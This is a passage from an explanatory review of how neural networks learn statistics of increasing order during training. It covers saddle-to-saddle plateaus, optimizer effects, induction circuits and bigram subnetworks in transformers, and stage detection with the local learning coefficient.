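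Simulations matched the different predictions of the two mechanisms. Giving all modes the same strength removed every plateau except the initial one in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus, because the largest random starting values are closer together when there are more of them. Widening a linear network had little effect.

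A plateau in these networks thus ends when another unit starts to contribute, which may not be when the network starts to use a new statistic. Linear self-attention can have several plateaus even when the data contain no differences in strength. The number and length of plateaus are therefore poor evidence about statistical order unless other evidence shows what the network learned at each one.

A network can also learn things in order without visible plateaus. With moderately larger starting weights, the plateaus in the simulations faded, but the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. With large random starting weights, the saddle-to-saddle pattern generally disappears. Networks that use the tanh function probably don't follow this pattern either, because their early weights don't keep them on a path to the next saddle.

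The analysis of moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks, although Zhang's group saw similar patterns in simulations of deeper ones. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) have since proved that, along the best direction for escaping the first saddle, one mode of the weights in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other. In layer 16, that is a factor of at least 2. Deep networks therefore also seem to start with something close to a single mode.

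### A different optimizer can change the sequence

If the sequence arises because gradient descent changes the weights much more along strong modes than along weak ones, an optimizer that changes them by about the same amount along every mode should remove the sequence. Muon, which the developers of the large language model DeepSeek-V4 used, does this by rescaling each update.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyzes a simplified version of the optimizer in linear networks. All modes grow at the same speed from the start, and the time a mode takes to finish is proportional to √s. In the example with strengths 3 and 1, the weak mode would now finish first, and the strong one would take about 1.7 times as long. The network avoids the saddles and the plateaus that come with them. In linear attention, gradient descent learns one head at a time, while simplified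 Muon learns all the heads together.

The researchers tested the full version of Muon on handwritten digits with one added lit pixel, whose position gave away the class. A convolutional network relied on the digit's shape alone at first, and it started using the pixel much later when trained with SGD than with Muon. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD did worse than Muon on images without it, apparently because the pixel had become the stronger clue. A pixel's mean is a first-order statistic at any brightness, so the result changed because of the clue's strength, not its order. However, the experiment doesn't cleanly compare statistics of different orders, because the average image also differs from digit to digit.

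This limits explanations based on linear networks and saddles. They describe gradient descent from small weights, and the sequence they predict may not occur in a model trained another way. Dragutinović and colleagues did not compare statistics of different orders, so their study does not show whether models trained with Muon still learn averages and correlations before higher-order structure.

### Higher orders need more examples

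A network learns a fourth-order signal later than an equally strong second-order one because it needs more examples to detect it. Suppose two classes differ only along one hidden direction in d dimensions, and the difference first appears in statistics of order k. Let α be the overlap between the network's weight vector and that direction, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A random vector in 1,000 dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√1000, or 0.032, with any particular direction.

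A statistic of order k enters the loss as α^k, so its slope is proportional to α^(k−1). If h is the step size, each new example moves α in the right direction by about h·α^(k−1) on average. The example also adds a random error of about h. After n examples, the signal has added up to n·h·α^(k−1), while the random errors partly cancel and come to about h√n. To make progress, the signal must be at least as large as the initial overlap, and the noise must be smaller than it:

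n·h·α^(k−1) ≥ α

h√n ≤ α

Smaller steps reduce the noise but require more examples. Combining the two conditions gives n ≥ 1/α^(2(k−1)), and since α starts at about 1/√d, this means

n ≥ d^(k−1)

This sketch matches a theorem that Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved in 2021 for a single neuron that sees each example once. For second-order signals, about d log² d examples are enough. With d = 1,000 and constant factors left out, the numbers are:

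| Order at which the signal first appears | Starting value of α^(k−1) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | about 48,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 | about 1 million |
| 4 | 0.00003 | about 1 billion |

Here a statistic's order does determine when it is learned. Even a strong higher-order signal contributes little to the gradient at first, because an untrained network's weights are nearly orthogonal to the direction that carries the signal.

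Varying the size of the training set instead of the length of training produces the same effect. When Refinetti and colleagues trained their perceptron on a small fixed set of examples, it did as well on real data with examples from a Gaussian clone as with real ones. Real examples gave better results only when the set was larger. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain such shifts without referring to gradient descent. They treat learning as compression. A complex rule takes more space to write down, so it is worth using only if it saves enough space in describing the data. These savings grow with the amount of data, so the best choice shifts from simple features to complex ones. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched features in the same sequence as an ideal compressor. This account concerns what a network should learn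 from a given amount of data, so it doesn't directly predict the order of learning within a single training run.

### How low-order statistics can speed up higher ones

The estimate for the fourth order, taken literally, is far too high for real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the cube of that is about 29 billion. But in the clone experiments, networks began to benefit from higher-order structure after about 50 steps, or 6,400 images.

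Bardone and Goldt (2024) proposed a reason in *Sliding Down the Stairs*. They trained a two-layer network with 128 inputs to tell Gaussian noise from artificial data. The artificial data differed from the noise in its mean along one direction and in its variance along another, u. Along a third direction, v, its values clustered around two points but had the same mean and variance as the noise, so they differed from the noise only in statistics of the fourth order and above. Two hidden random numbers, or latent variables, determined where each example fell along u and v.

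When the latent variables were independent, the network learned the mean, then the variance, and finally the clusters, with long plateaus in between. It took at least a million steps to find the clusters. When the researchers made the sign of the latent variable for u determine the cluster along v, the plateaus disappeared, and the network began to use higher-order information after about 10,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, a network of the same kind also improved without a plateau between using Gaussian and higher-order information.

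The equations for a single neuron show why the link matters. Early in training, its overlaps with the two directions grow at approximately these rates:

α_u: 2a·α_u + c·α_v

α_v: c·α_u + 4b·α_v³

Here a, b and c are constants, and c is zero if the latent variables are independent. In that case α_v grows only through its own cube, and when d is 1,000 that cube starts at about 0.00003. If the latent variables are positively correlated, the growing overlap with u also pulls the weights towards v. Bardone and Goldt proved that about d log² d examples are then enough to learn both directions, so the number needed to learn v falls from about 1 billion to about 48,000.

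Linking the latent variables also puts some information about v into the covariance, so the network might have been using only second-order information. To check, they tested it on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. The results matched for only about 10,000 steps, after which the network did better on the original data, so it was also using higher-order information. The covariance apparently gave some neurons a useful starting direction, and the network then learned from the higher-order statistics. Tilting u and v towards each other without linking the latent variables did not speed up learning.

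The proof for a single neuron requires its initial overlaps with u and v to have the same sign, which happens in half of all runs. If the signs differ, the link can push both overlaps towards zero. The wide networks in the simulations did not have this problem, probably because some of their neurons always start with matching signs. The proof covers only the early part of training, before the network has found the two directions.

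Networks may show a distributional simplicity bias because low-order statistics are easier to find, but learning those statistics can also be the reason networks find higher-order ones so soon afterwards. The faster learning with natural-looking Fourier amplitudes fits this idea. When low-order and higher-order statistics are linked in this way, the stages blend into each other, so clear boundaries between orders should be uncommon.

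### The same question in image generators

*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) extended the experiments and the mathematics to diffusion models, which learn without class labels. The researchers trained a U-Net, a convolutional network common in such models, to predict the noise added to greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Throughout training, they measured its loss on real images and on two Gaussian clones, one matching the mean of the real images and the other matching their mean and covariance.

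At first the network's loss was the same on all three. It then did better on the real images and the second clone, which had the right covariance, than on the first clone, so it had begun to use correlations. Its loss on the real images equalled its loss on the second clone for about the first 1,000 steps, then fell below it. The sequence was the same on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, although the curves were noisier.

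The match could also mean that the U-Net was still computing a nearly linear function for its first 1,000 steps. The squared error of a linear denoiser depends only on means and covariances, so its loss would be identical on real images and on the second clone. The statistics and the complexity of the function could have changed together in the U-Net, whereas in the perceptron the statistics changed while the function stayed equally simple.

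For the theory, the researchers used a denoiser with a single hidden unit, and data with the same kinds of hidden direction as Bardone and Goldt's. They defined the diffusion information exponent, k, as the lowest order at which the data differ from Gaussian noise and the denoiser's loss is sensitive to that difference. Learning takes roughly d^(k−1) examples. The exponent depends on the network's nonlinear function as well as on the data, so the same statistic can be easy for one network to learn and hard for another.

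The exponent is 4 for a direction visible only in the fourth cumulant, which explains the cubic growth mentioned earlier. Correlated latent variables speed up learning here too. For the greyscale images, d is 1,024, so d³ is about 1 billion. The U-Net had processed only about 100,000 images, counting repeats, when it began to use higher-order statistics. Better algorithms might need only d² examples, but that is still about 1 million. The researchers conclude that the gap probably arises because higher-order statistics are completely isolated in their simplest model but not in real images.

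The proofs also depend on rescaling the hidden unit's weight vector to length 1 after every step. Without it, the weights can shrink towards zero before they find the hidden direction, and the denoiser never learns it. This happens with many common nonlinear functions, and even with the one that would make the best possible denoiser for the data.

Wider networks avoided the problem in experiments. A network with 100 hidden units found the fourth-order direction without rescaling, whether it was trained with SGD or Adam, a widely used variant of SGD. A network with one hidden unit failed to find it when trained with Adam. Depth helped networks with tanh or sigmoid functions but harmed those with a squared ReLU, probably because repeated squaring made their internal values explode. Even on the same data, a network's width, depth and nonlinear function can affect whether it ever learns a higher-order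 statistic.

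## What changes inside a transformer when it moves to longer patterns?

A transformer can use a statistic only if some part of the network brings together the tokens that the statistic involves. It needs no context to predict from word frequencies, but it must search the whole input to predict from word pairs in the current text. The move to longer patterns should therefore produce detectable changes in particular weights and attention heads, and researchers have looked for these changes in trained language models and in small models built for the purpose.

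### What each kind of prediction requires

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The model can also add a fixed number, called an output bias, to each token's score, whatever the input. If each token's bias equals the logarithm of its frequency and nothing else affects the scores, softmax returns the unigram frequencies. In the toy corpus from earlier, a bias of ln 0.3 would give "the" a probability of 0.3 in every context.

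Networks tend to learn word frequencies first, so *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) tested translation models whose biases were set to match those frequencies from the start. In BERT and GPT-2, *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found a bias in the last block that raises the probability of common words and lowers that of rare ones. Shrinking this bias made the generated text more varied but kept it fluent, so the models store at least some of their frequency information separately from the rest of what they learned.

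Bigrams require a map from the current token to the next. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed how a transformer with no layers provides one. Such a model multiplies the current token's one-hot list t by the embedding table W_E, then by an output table W_U:

scores = W_U W_E t

A zero-layer transformer receives no information from other positions, so the best it can do is approximate the bigram log-probabilities. Every larger transformer contains the same direct path from input token to output, which often handles pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

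For anything longer, the model needs attention, the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. With one attention layer and nothing else, the score for next token C when the current token is B comes to:

direct(B, C) + Σ_A attention(B, A) × effect(A, C)

The sum runs over the tokens A in the context, and each further head adds another sum like it. Elhage's group describe this model as a bigram predictor combined with many "skip-trigrams" of the form "A … B C". The head's attention to A depends on both A and B, but what it then adds to C's score depends on A alone, so a single head can't use the same A to favour one next token after B and a different one after B′.

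With enough attention heads, one layer can reproduce an n-gram predictor exactly. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) proves that n − 1 heads are enough if each attends to exactly one position. Each head copies the token at a fixed distance, so together they gather all n − 1 tokens of context at one position, where the model can look up the next-token probabilities. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

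All these mechanisms store the statistic in the weights. Context statistics need different ones:

| Prediction | Source of the statistic | A sufficient mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Corpus | An output bias |
| Bigram | Corpus | A map from the current token to the next |
| Trigram or longer | Corpus | Attention to earlier positions, and a map from those tokens to the next |
| Token frequencies in the text so far | Context | A head that attends equally to all tokens so far |
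| Bigrams in the text so far | Context | Two heads in successive layers |

### The induction circuit, step by step

The last row describes the induction circuit, which consists of an induction head and a supporting attention head in an earlier layer. Suppose the input is "A B C A" and the model has to predict what follows the second A.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
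| Copy of the preceding token, added by the first head | none | A | B | C |
| Does the copy match the current token, A? | no | yes | no | no |

The helper, called a previous-token head, copies into each position the token just before it. Position 2 now holds its own token, B, and the information that A came before it. The induction head at position 4 searches for a position whose copied token matches the current token, A. It finds position 2 and raises the score of the token there, so the model predicts B. The same process predicts "Vorley" after "Tamsin" in the earlier example.

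A single layer can't easily do this. A head at position 4 could find the first A, but position 1 holds no information about what came next, because information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a proof that a one-layer, one-head model would need an exponentially larger internal representation than a two-layer model for the same task. The paper itself shows that two layers are enough for in-context n-grams of any length. In experiments, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

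### Bigram subnetworks in trained models

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the machinery behind corpus bigrams in trained Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They froze the weights and gave each one a switch with an adjustable value between 0 (off) and 1 (on). Gradient descent then changed only the switches, to minimise

cross-entropy with the bigram distribution + λ × average switch value

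The first term rewards bigram predictions, and the second penalises leaving weights on. A larger λ makes this penalty heavier. During the search, the switches gradually moved to fully on or fully off. The embedding and output tables stayed on throughout.

In every model, the search found a subnetwork whose losses on individual tokens had a correlation above 0.95 with those of a bigram predictor. The correlation levelled off once the subnetwork had about 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, 0.17% of the weights outside the embedding and output tables were enough for a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

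The largest share of these weights was in the first layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, which makes it a plausible place for a map from the current token to the next. Chang and Bergen also measured how far each layer's activations would have to rotate to line up with the model's input or its final output. In GPT-2 large, the first layer raised the typical angle to the input from 0 to 56 degrees and lowered the angle to the output from 71 to 46. The bigram subnetworks reproduced this shift, but random subnetworks of the same size mostly did not.

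A search that rewards bigram predictions might assemble a bigram predictor from weights that the model uses for something else. The search had some success even in untrained networks, especially when the researchers inserted trained embeddings. Removing the subnetwork from the full model is therefore a more informative test. Its removal greatly increased the loss on ordinary text and made the model repeat a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from each layer had almost no effect.

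Removing the bigram subnetwork did about as much damage as removing a slightly larger subnetwork that the researchers had trained to imitate the full model with as few weights as possible. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, this second subnetwork contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. The removal test shows that the model depends on the bigram subnetwork's weights, but perhaps not only for bigrams. Later layers take the first layer's output as their input, so damage to the first layer could disrupt all of them.

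Chang and Bergen repeated the search for a bigram subnetwork at 16 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. The subnetwork's correlation with bigram predictions peaked at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions most resembled them. They estimate that a subnetwork of 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of 0.949 at that point but only 0.919 at step 143,000, the end of training. They suggest that later training adapts some of the same weights for more refined predictions. The subnetwork also spread out, and by the end about 18% of its weights were in attention layers.

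### Why the bigram map can form before attention

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived approximate formulas for a transformer's weights early in training. Their model has attention layers but no MLPs, and it starts from very small weights. If s is the number of steps and η the learning rate, the output table is approximately sη × B, where the entry of B for current token i and next token j is

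P(i) × (P(j | i) − 1/V)

P(i) is the frequency of i, P(j | i) is the bigram probability, and V is the vocabulary size. The output table therefore begins as a table of bigram statistics. The value weights, which determine what information a head passes on, grow roughly as (sη)², and the weights that determine where a head attends grow roughly as (sη)⁴. While sη is much smaller than 1, the output table has grown far more than either set of weights.

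The delay occurs because these weights multiply one another. Changing what a head passes on has no effect until the output table can turn it into a prediction, and changing where the head attends has no effect until it passes something on. Rende and colleagues' factored-attention networks learned their last layer first for a similar reason. In experiments on natural text, Im's group found that the weights closely matched the formulas, including somewhat beyond the early period the theory covers.

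### A fresh Markov chain for every sequence

In natural text, a model can predict the next word using pair frequencies from the whole corpus, from the current context or from both. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) ruled out relying on corpus frequencies by generating each training sequence from a new Markov chain, a process in which the next token depends only on the current one. For each sequence, they randomly drew the probabilities of moving from one token to the next, usually with just two or three tokens. A model therefore can't succeed by memorising pairs and has to count them as it reads.

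Suppose the tokens are a, b and c, and the sequence so far is "a b a c a b a". The first three occurrences of a are followed by b, c and b, so plain counting gives b a probability of 2/3 and c 1/3. A better predictor allows for the small number of observations by adding 1 to every count:

P(next = j) = (times j followed the current token + 1) / (times anything followed it + number of different tokens)

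This gives b a probability of 3/6, c 2/6 and a 1/6. A predictor that uses only how often each token has occurred would instead assign the highest probability to a.

Edelman's group trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on this task. The models began with uniform predictions, quickly moved to predicting from the token frequencies in the context, and stayed near that solution for a long time with little improvement. Then the loss dropped sharply as they switched to in-context bigrams, a switch that one-layer models never made. The group confirmed this sequence by measuring how far the model's predictions diverged from those of each strategy. By the end of training, first-layer heads attended to the preceding token, and second-layer heads attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, as in the induction circuit.

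When each token depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through four phases: they predicted uniformly, then used unigram, bigram and finally trigram statistics from the context. Models with a single head got no further than bigrams.

### Evidence that the simpler solution causes a delay

The long middle phase could help the model reach the bigram solution or delay it. To test this, Edelman's group trained transformers on chains whose token frequencies carried no information. A two-token chain, for example, produces both tokens equally often in the long run if it is equally likely to switch from either one. These transformers learned the bigram solution much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. Removing the frequency signal also changes the transition probabilities, which may have made pairs easier to learn in other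 ways. The group therefore concludes only that the simpler solution may delay the bigram solution.

Their analysis of a simplified model suggests how it might do so. The model has one set of weights for how far back the first layer attends and another for which tokens the second layer matches. At the first step of gradient descent, the second layer starts learning the right solution, which is to match each token with itself. The first layer, however, gets a misleading signal that favours the current position over the preceding one. A first layer that attends to the current position, combined with a second layer that still treats all tokens alike, is exactly the unigram solution. The first layer gets a useful signal only at the second step, once the second layer has partly learned to match tokens. The strong bias towards the current position is absent when the chains' token frequencies are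 uninformative.

The same calculation predicted that, as a side effect, the first layer would temporarily tend to attend to tokens three or five positions back as well as one. The full transformers also did this shortly before the loss dropped. But the simplified model spent little or no time at the unigram solution, so it does not fully explain the transformers' long plateau.

Low-order statistics can therefore help or hinder the learning of higher-order ones. In Bardone and Goldt's experiments, the low-order signal gave the network a useful starting direction because it shared a hidden cause with the higher-order signal. In the transformer, token frequencies instead favor attention patterns that the bigram solution doesn't need.

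The unlimited supply of new chains is also unrealistic, as *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes. A model trained on a fixed set of chains can memorise them. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that such a model has four possible strategies. It can count single tokens or pairs in the context, and it can use the counts either to recognise a chain from training or to estimate a new one. The model can therefore switch between recognising and estimating chains, as well as progress from unigrams to bigrams.

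### Why training slows down at shorter n-grams

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, proved that the solutions for shorter n-grams are places where gradient descent has almost nothing to follow. They start from a formula for the gradient of the loss with respect to any weight θ:

E[ Σ_j (model's probability of j − true probability of j) × ∂ log(model's probability of j)/∂θ ]

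The first factor is the model's error, and the second measures how a small change in the weight would alter the prediction. Suppose a model predicts the next token from only the last one, but the one before it also matters. That earlier token is X or Y, equally often. The true probability that the next token is b is 0.9 if the earlier token is X and 0.1 if it is Y. The model can't distinguish the two cases, so it predicts 0.5 in both, and its errors are −0.4 and +0.4. If changing a weight shifts both predictions equally, the errors cancel and the gradient is zero, so no small change to that weight will help even though the model is wrong in both cases.

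A weight can escape this cancellation only if changing it affects the prediction differently after X than after Y. No weight can do that in the solutions Varre's group constructed. The head that could fetch the older token outputs zero, and the second layer's weights for reading that head are also zero, so changing either one alone has no effect. Adding an inactive unit creates a saddle in Zhang and colleagues' analysis for the same reason.

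The theorem covers a simplified two-layer transformer trained on in-context n-grams. For any k smaller than n, it bounds the size of the gradient at a solution that counts k-grams in the context:

√c × (average squared counting error) + T√c × e^(−c)

This leaves out constant factors. T is the sequence length, and c is the scale of the attention weights. The first term arises because counts from a finite sequence only approximate the true k-gram probabilities. The second arises because attention never concentrates perfectly on the matching positions. This second term shrinks quickly as c grows. With T = 1,000, raising c from 10 to 20 reduces it from 0.14 to about 0.000009. Varre and colleagues call these solutions "near-stationary" because the gradient is exactly zero only when T and c are both infinite.

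The theorem also assumes that the model trains on unlimited data and without regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. The paper describes infinite sequence length as the hardest assumption to drop, since it is unclear which predictor a transformer learns from short sequences, even at the end of training. The experiments used sequences of just 32 tokens, but the loss still went through distinct plateaus. In a run on 4-gram data, the plateaus were at the losses of the shorter n-gram predictors.

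A model that reaches one of these solutions should improve very slowly until random variation or the curvature of the loss moves it away. The theorem doesn't prove that training will reach such a solution or predict how long the plateau will last. It also doesn't explain why a model uses the nearest token first, because the argument can be extended to show that, under certain assumptions, a predictor that matches only the token two places back is near-stationary too, and that token is just as informative in this kind of random data. The theorem concerns counts made from the context, so it can't directly explain why a model's predictions resemble corpus n-grams of increasing length.

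### Whether the model keeps its old circuits

In Varre's trigram experiment, the attention patterns of the two first-layer heads changed from one plateau to the next. Both heads initially attended to all earlier tokens equally, and on the next plateau both attended to the preceding token. Finally, one switched to the token two places back while the other continued to attend to the preceding token, so the model kept its bigram mechanism and repurposed a redundant head.

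Yüksel and colleagues saw the same thing in their task with three groups of influential positions. All the heads first attended to the most influential group, then one head at a time moved to the next group. While a head is moving, it still attends partly to the old group, so what it has learned about the new group interferes with the prediction based on the old one. The remaining heads adjust their output to cancel this interference. When the researchers gave all heads the same initial weights, none could move to another group, and the model learned only the first pattern.

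A mature circuit for longer patterns can also give some weight to shorter ones. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that an induction circuit can weight each earlier position by e^(β × m), where m is the number of context tokens that match and β is the scale of the attention weights. For bigrams, m is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the sequence "a b a c a b a", six positions have a token before them. Three of them (b, c and b) follow an a and so match, while the other three, all of them a, do not. The prediction then depends on β:

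| β | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1.6 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The circuit predicts from token frequencies when β is zero and from exact bigram counts when β is very large. In between, it mixes the two, and at β = 1.6 it comes close to the best possible prediction of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. A transformer can therefore move from unigrams to bigrams by strengthening one set of weights, with no separate unigram circuit to discard.

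Trained transformers used this mixture when it helped. D'Angelo's group trained them on sequences in which each token depended on the previous two. When contexts that shared their most recent token had similar continuations, the models attended to partial matches as well as full ones, and gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to a match on the older one. When different contexts had unrelated continuations, the models used partial matches only if they had no other way to allow for small counts. If each sequence began with a special marker, they instead attended to exact matches and gave a fixed share of attention to the marker, which has the same effect as adding a constant to every count. These models had finished training, so they may have learned to use partial matches because it was useful, rather than keeping them from an earlier phase.

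Models trained on natural language also keep much of the circuitry they form early in training. Michaelov and colleagues found that Pythia still contained its bigram subnetwork, and still depended on it, long after its predictions had moved away from bigrams.

Circuits do not always last. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied transformers that first learned to answer from examples in the context and later relied on associations stored in their weights. The in-context strategy was faster to learn, but using stored associations had an advantage in the long run. The in-context strategy persisted when the researchers removed that advantage by making the example in the context identical to the item the model was asked about.

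## Do training stages begin and end where a new statistic is learned?

Michaelov and colleagues divided training into three phases according to how strongly word frequency and 5-gram scores predicted a model's output. These phases match n-gram learning by definition. To test whether stages begin and end when a model learns a new statistic, researchers have to set the boundaries using some other measurement, then check what the model was learning at those points. Training loss is rarely enough to set the boundaries, because it tends to fall smoothly in language models.

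*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) uses the local learning coefficient (LLC) to divide training into stages. A lower LLC means that more small changes to a model's weights leave its loss nearly unchanged. The LLC depends only on the weights and the loss, so it involves no assumptions about n-grams.

### How the local learning coefficient works

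Suppose a model's weights are at a minimum of the loss. Now take all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is at most ε higher, and measure the volume they fill. The volume shrinks as ε shrinks, and the LLC, written λ, is the power that describes how fast:

volume ≈ c × ε^λ

Here c is a constant, and the full formula can include a logarithmic factor. A model with a single weight w, whose best value is 0, shows what λ measures:

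| Loss near the minimum | Volume with loss up to ε | Effect of making ε 10,000 times smaller | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 100 times smaller | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.2ε^(1/2) | 100 times smaller | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 10 times smaller | 1/4 |
| Always 0 | Does not depend on ε | None | 0 |

In simple cases with several independent weights, their contributions to λ add up. A model with d weights that each add a w² term to the loss has λ = d/2, and a weight the model doesn't use adds nothing. The LLC therefore also measures complexity, similar to a count of the weights that matter. It doesn't depend on how steep the minimum is, since w² and 100w² have the same λ.

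Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a transformer with millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues used an estimator that takes a random walk from a checkpoint through nearby settings of the weights. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss, some random noise, and a pull back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

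where n is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. If the weights have a lot of freedom, the walk finds many settings with low loss, so the difference is small. For the loss w², the average loss of a long walk without the pull is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, as in the table. The group ran 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint of their main language model. This took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 6 hours to train the model.

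To find stage boundaries, they looked for plateaus in the LLC curve. They smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the step number, and placed a boundary wherever the slope reached zero or had a minimum close to zero. The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of logarithmic time and the definition of "close". Once they had made these choices, the procedure needed no further judgement.

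A plateau can be recognised only after the curve has left it, so the method finds stage boundaries in retrospect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how developers could monitor a chosen quantity during training and intervene when it leaves a set range, but adds that no published system does all of this at scale.

### Why a plateau might separate two stages

The rule comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different settings of the weights can give the same predictions. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. With n examples, most of the probability lies in the region of weights with the lowest free energy, F, which is approximately

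F = n × loss + λ × ln n

The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalises complexity. The first grows faster with n, so a larger amount of data can justify a more complex solution. Compare a simple solution that has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10 with a complex one that has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 30:

| Number of examples | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
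| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,176 |
| 20,000 | 10,099 | 10,097 |
| 40,000 | 20,106 | 19,918 |

The simple solution is preferable up to about 19,800 examples. The probability then shifts quickly to the complex solution, the loss drops, and the LLC rises. Between such shifts, the learner stays close to one solution and its LLC barely changes, so a plateau might separate two stages.

Gradient descent, however, follows a single setting of the weights as it changes step by step, rather than assigning probabilities to different settings. Lee and colleagues say the usual approach is to model the optimizer's path as an idealised Bayesian process and test the resulting predictions on real networks. Hoogland's group say the general connection between Bayesian learning and SGD is not yet understood. They point to an earlier study of small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and reconstruct it),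 in which Bayesian learning and SGD both jumped between solutions and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the jumps.

Applying the LLC during training is also a problem, because its definition requires a minimum of the loss and a mid-training checkpoint is rarely at one. The group found that the estimates were stable if the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but there is no accepted theory of why the estimator works away from a minimum.

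### Five stages in a small language model

The main language model in the study had two layers of attention heads, no MLPs and about 3.4 million weights. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile. The learning rate stayed constant, so a warm-up period can't explain the boundaries. The LLC curve had plateaus near steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, and the group then looked for changes in the model during each of the five stages:

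| Steps | Main change that the group found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions approach the bigram frequencies of the corpus |
| 900–6,500 | Token positions start to matter, and predictions of common 3-grams and 4-grams improve |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning appears |
| 17,000–50,000 | None |

The boundary at step 900 has the clearest link to a statistic. The group measured the cross-entropy between the corpus's bigram frequencies and the model's predictions. The cross-entropy was lowest around this boundary, at 0.3 nats (about 0.43 bits) above the minimum a perfect bigram predictor would achieve. After that, the model's predictions moved away from the bigram frequencies.

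A separate test supports this reading. Until step 900, removing the model's information about token positions barely changed its loss, as expected if the model was predicting from the current token alone. From then on, removing it raised the loss.

The two-layer model probably also learns word frequencies in the stage before step 900. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that early movement towards bigram frequencies came mainly from learning unigram frequencies. Other language models have gone through a distinct unigram phase, but the two-layer model's LLC curve has no boundary between unigrams and bigrams. The group suspects that its small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens made the plateau at step 900 more prominent, because each bigram is rarer with a larger vocabulary.

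The evidence on longer n-grams is more limited. To measure whether the model had learned common sequences in particular, the group divided the model's loss at the nth token of ordinary text by its loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams. This ratio improved greatly for 3-grams and 4-grams between steps 900 and 6,500. But the group made the n-grams by splitting strings that GPT-2 stores as one token, using their own smaller vocabulary. Many are single words split into pieces, such as "L/in/ux" and "P/y/th/on". The ratio shows that the model had learned to complete common words, but it is weaker evidence that the model had learned sequences of several words.

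The boundaries near steps 6,500 and 8,500 relate to the development of the induction circuit. Two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the preceding token, and two induction heads then developed in the second layer. In-context learning improved after that, meaning that the model's loss at the 500th token fell further below its loss at the 50th. The change after step 8,500 is therefore a shift from statistics of the corpus to statistics of the context, which are not necessarily of a higher order.

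### Where the stages do not fit

The LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, so the model became simpler by this measure while it was building a new mechanism. The free-energy argument explains moves to more complex solutions that fit better. A move to a simpler solution with the same loss would also lower the free energy, but an ideal Bayesian learner would not have preferred the more complex solution earlier. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may be related to interaction between heads, but they leave a full explanation as an open problem.

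They found no significant change in the model after step 17,000. They also trained the model from five random seeds. All five runs had the first four stages, but in three of them the final stage split into two.

The induction circuit started to form before the stage boundaries that appear to mark it. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that later formed the circuit began to write to and read from the same part of the model's internal activity, before any measurable change in the model's output or attention patterns. One can therefore date the start of in-context bigram learning in at least two ways, by the connections between heads or by the model's predictions.

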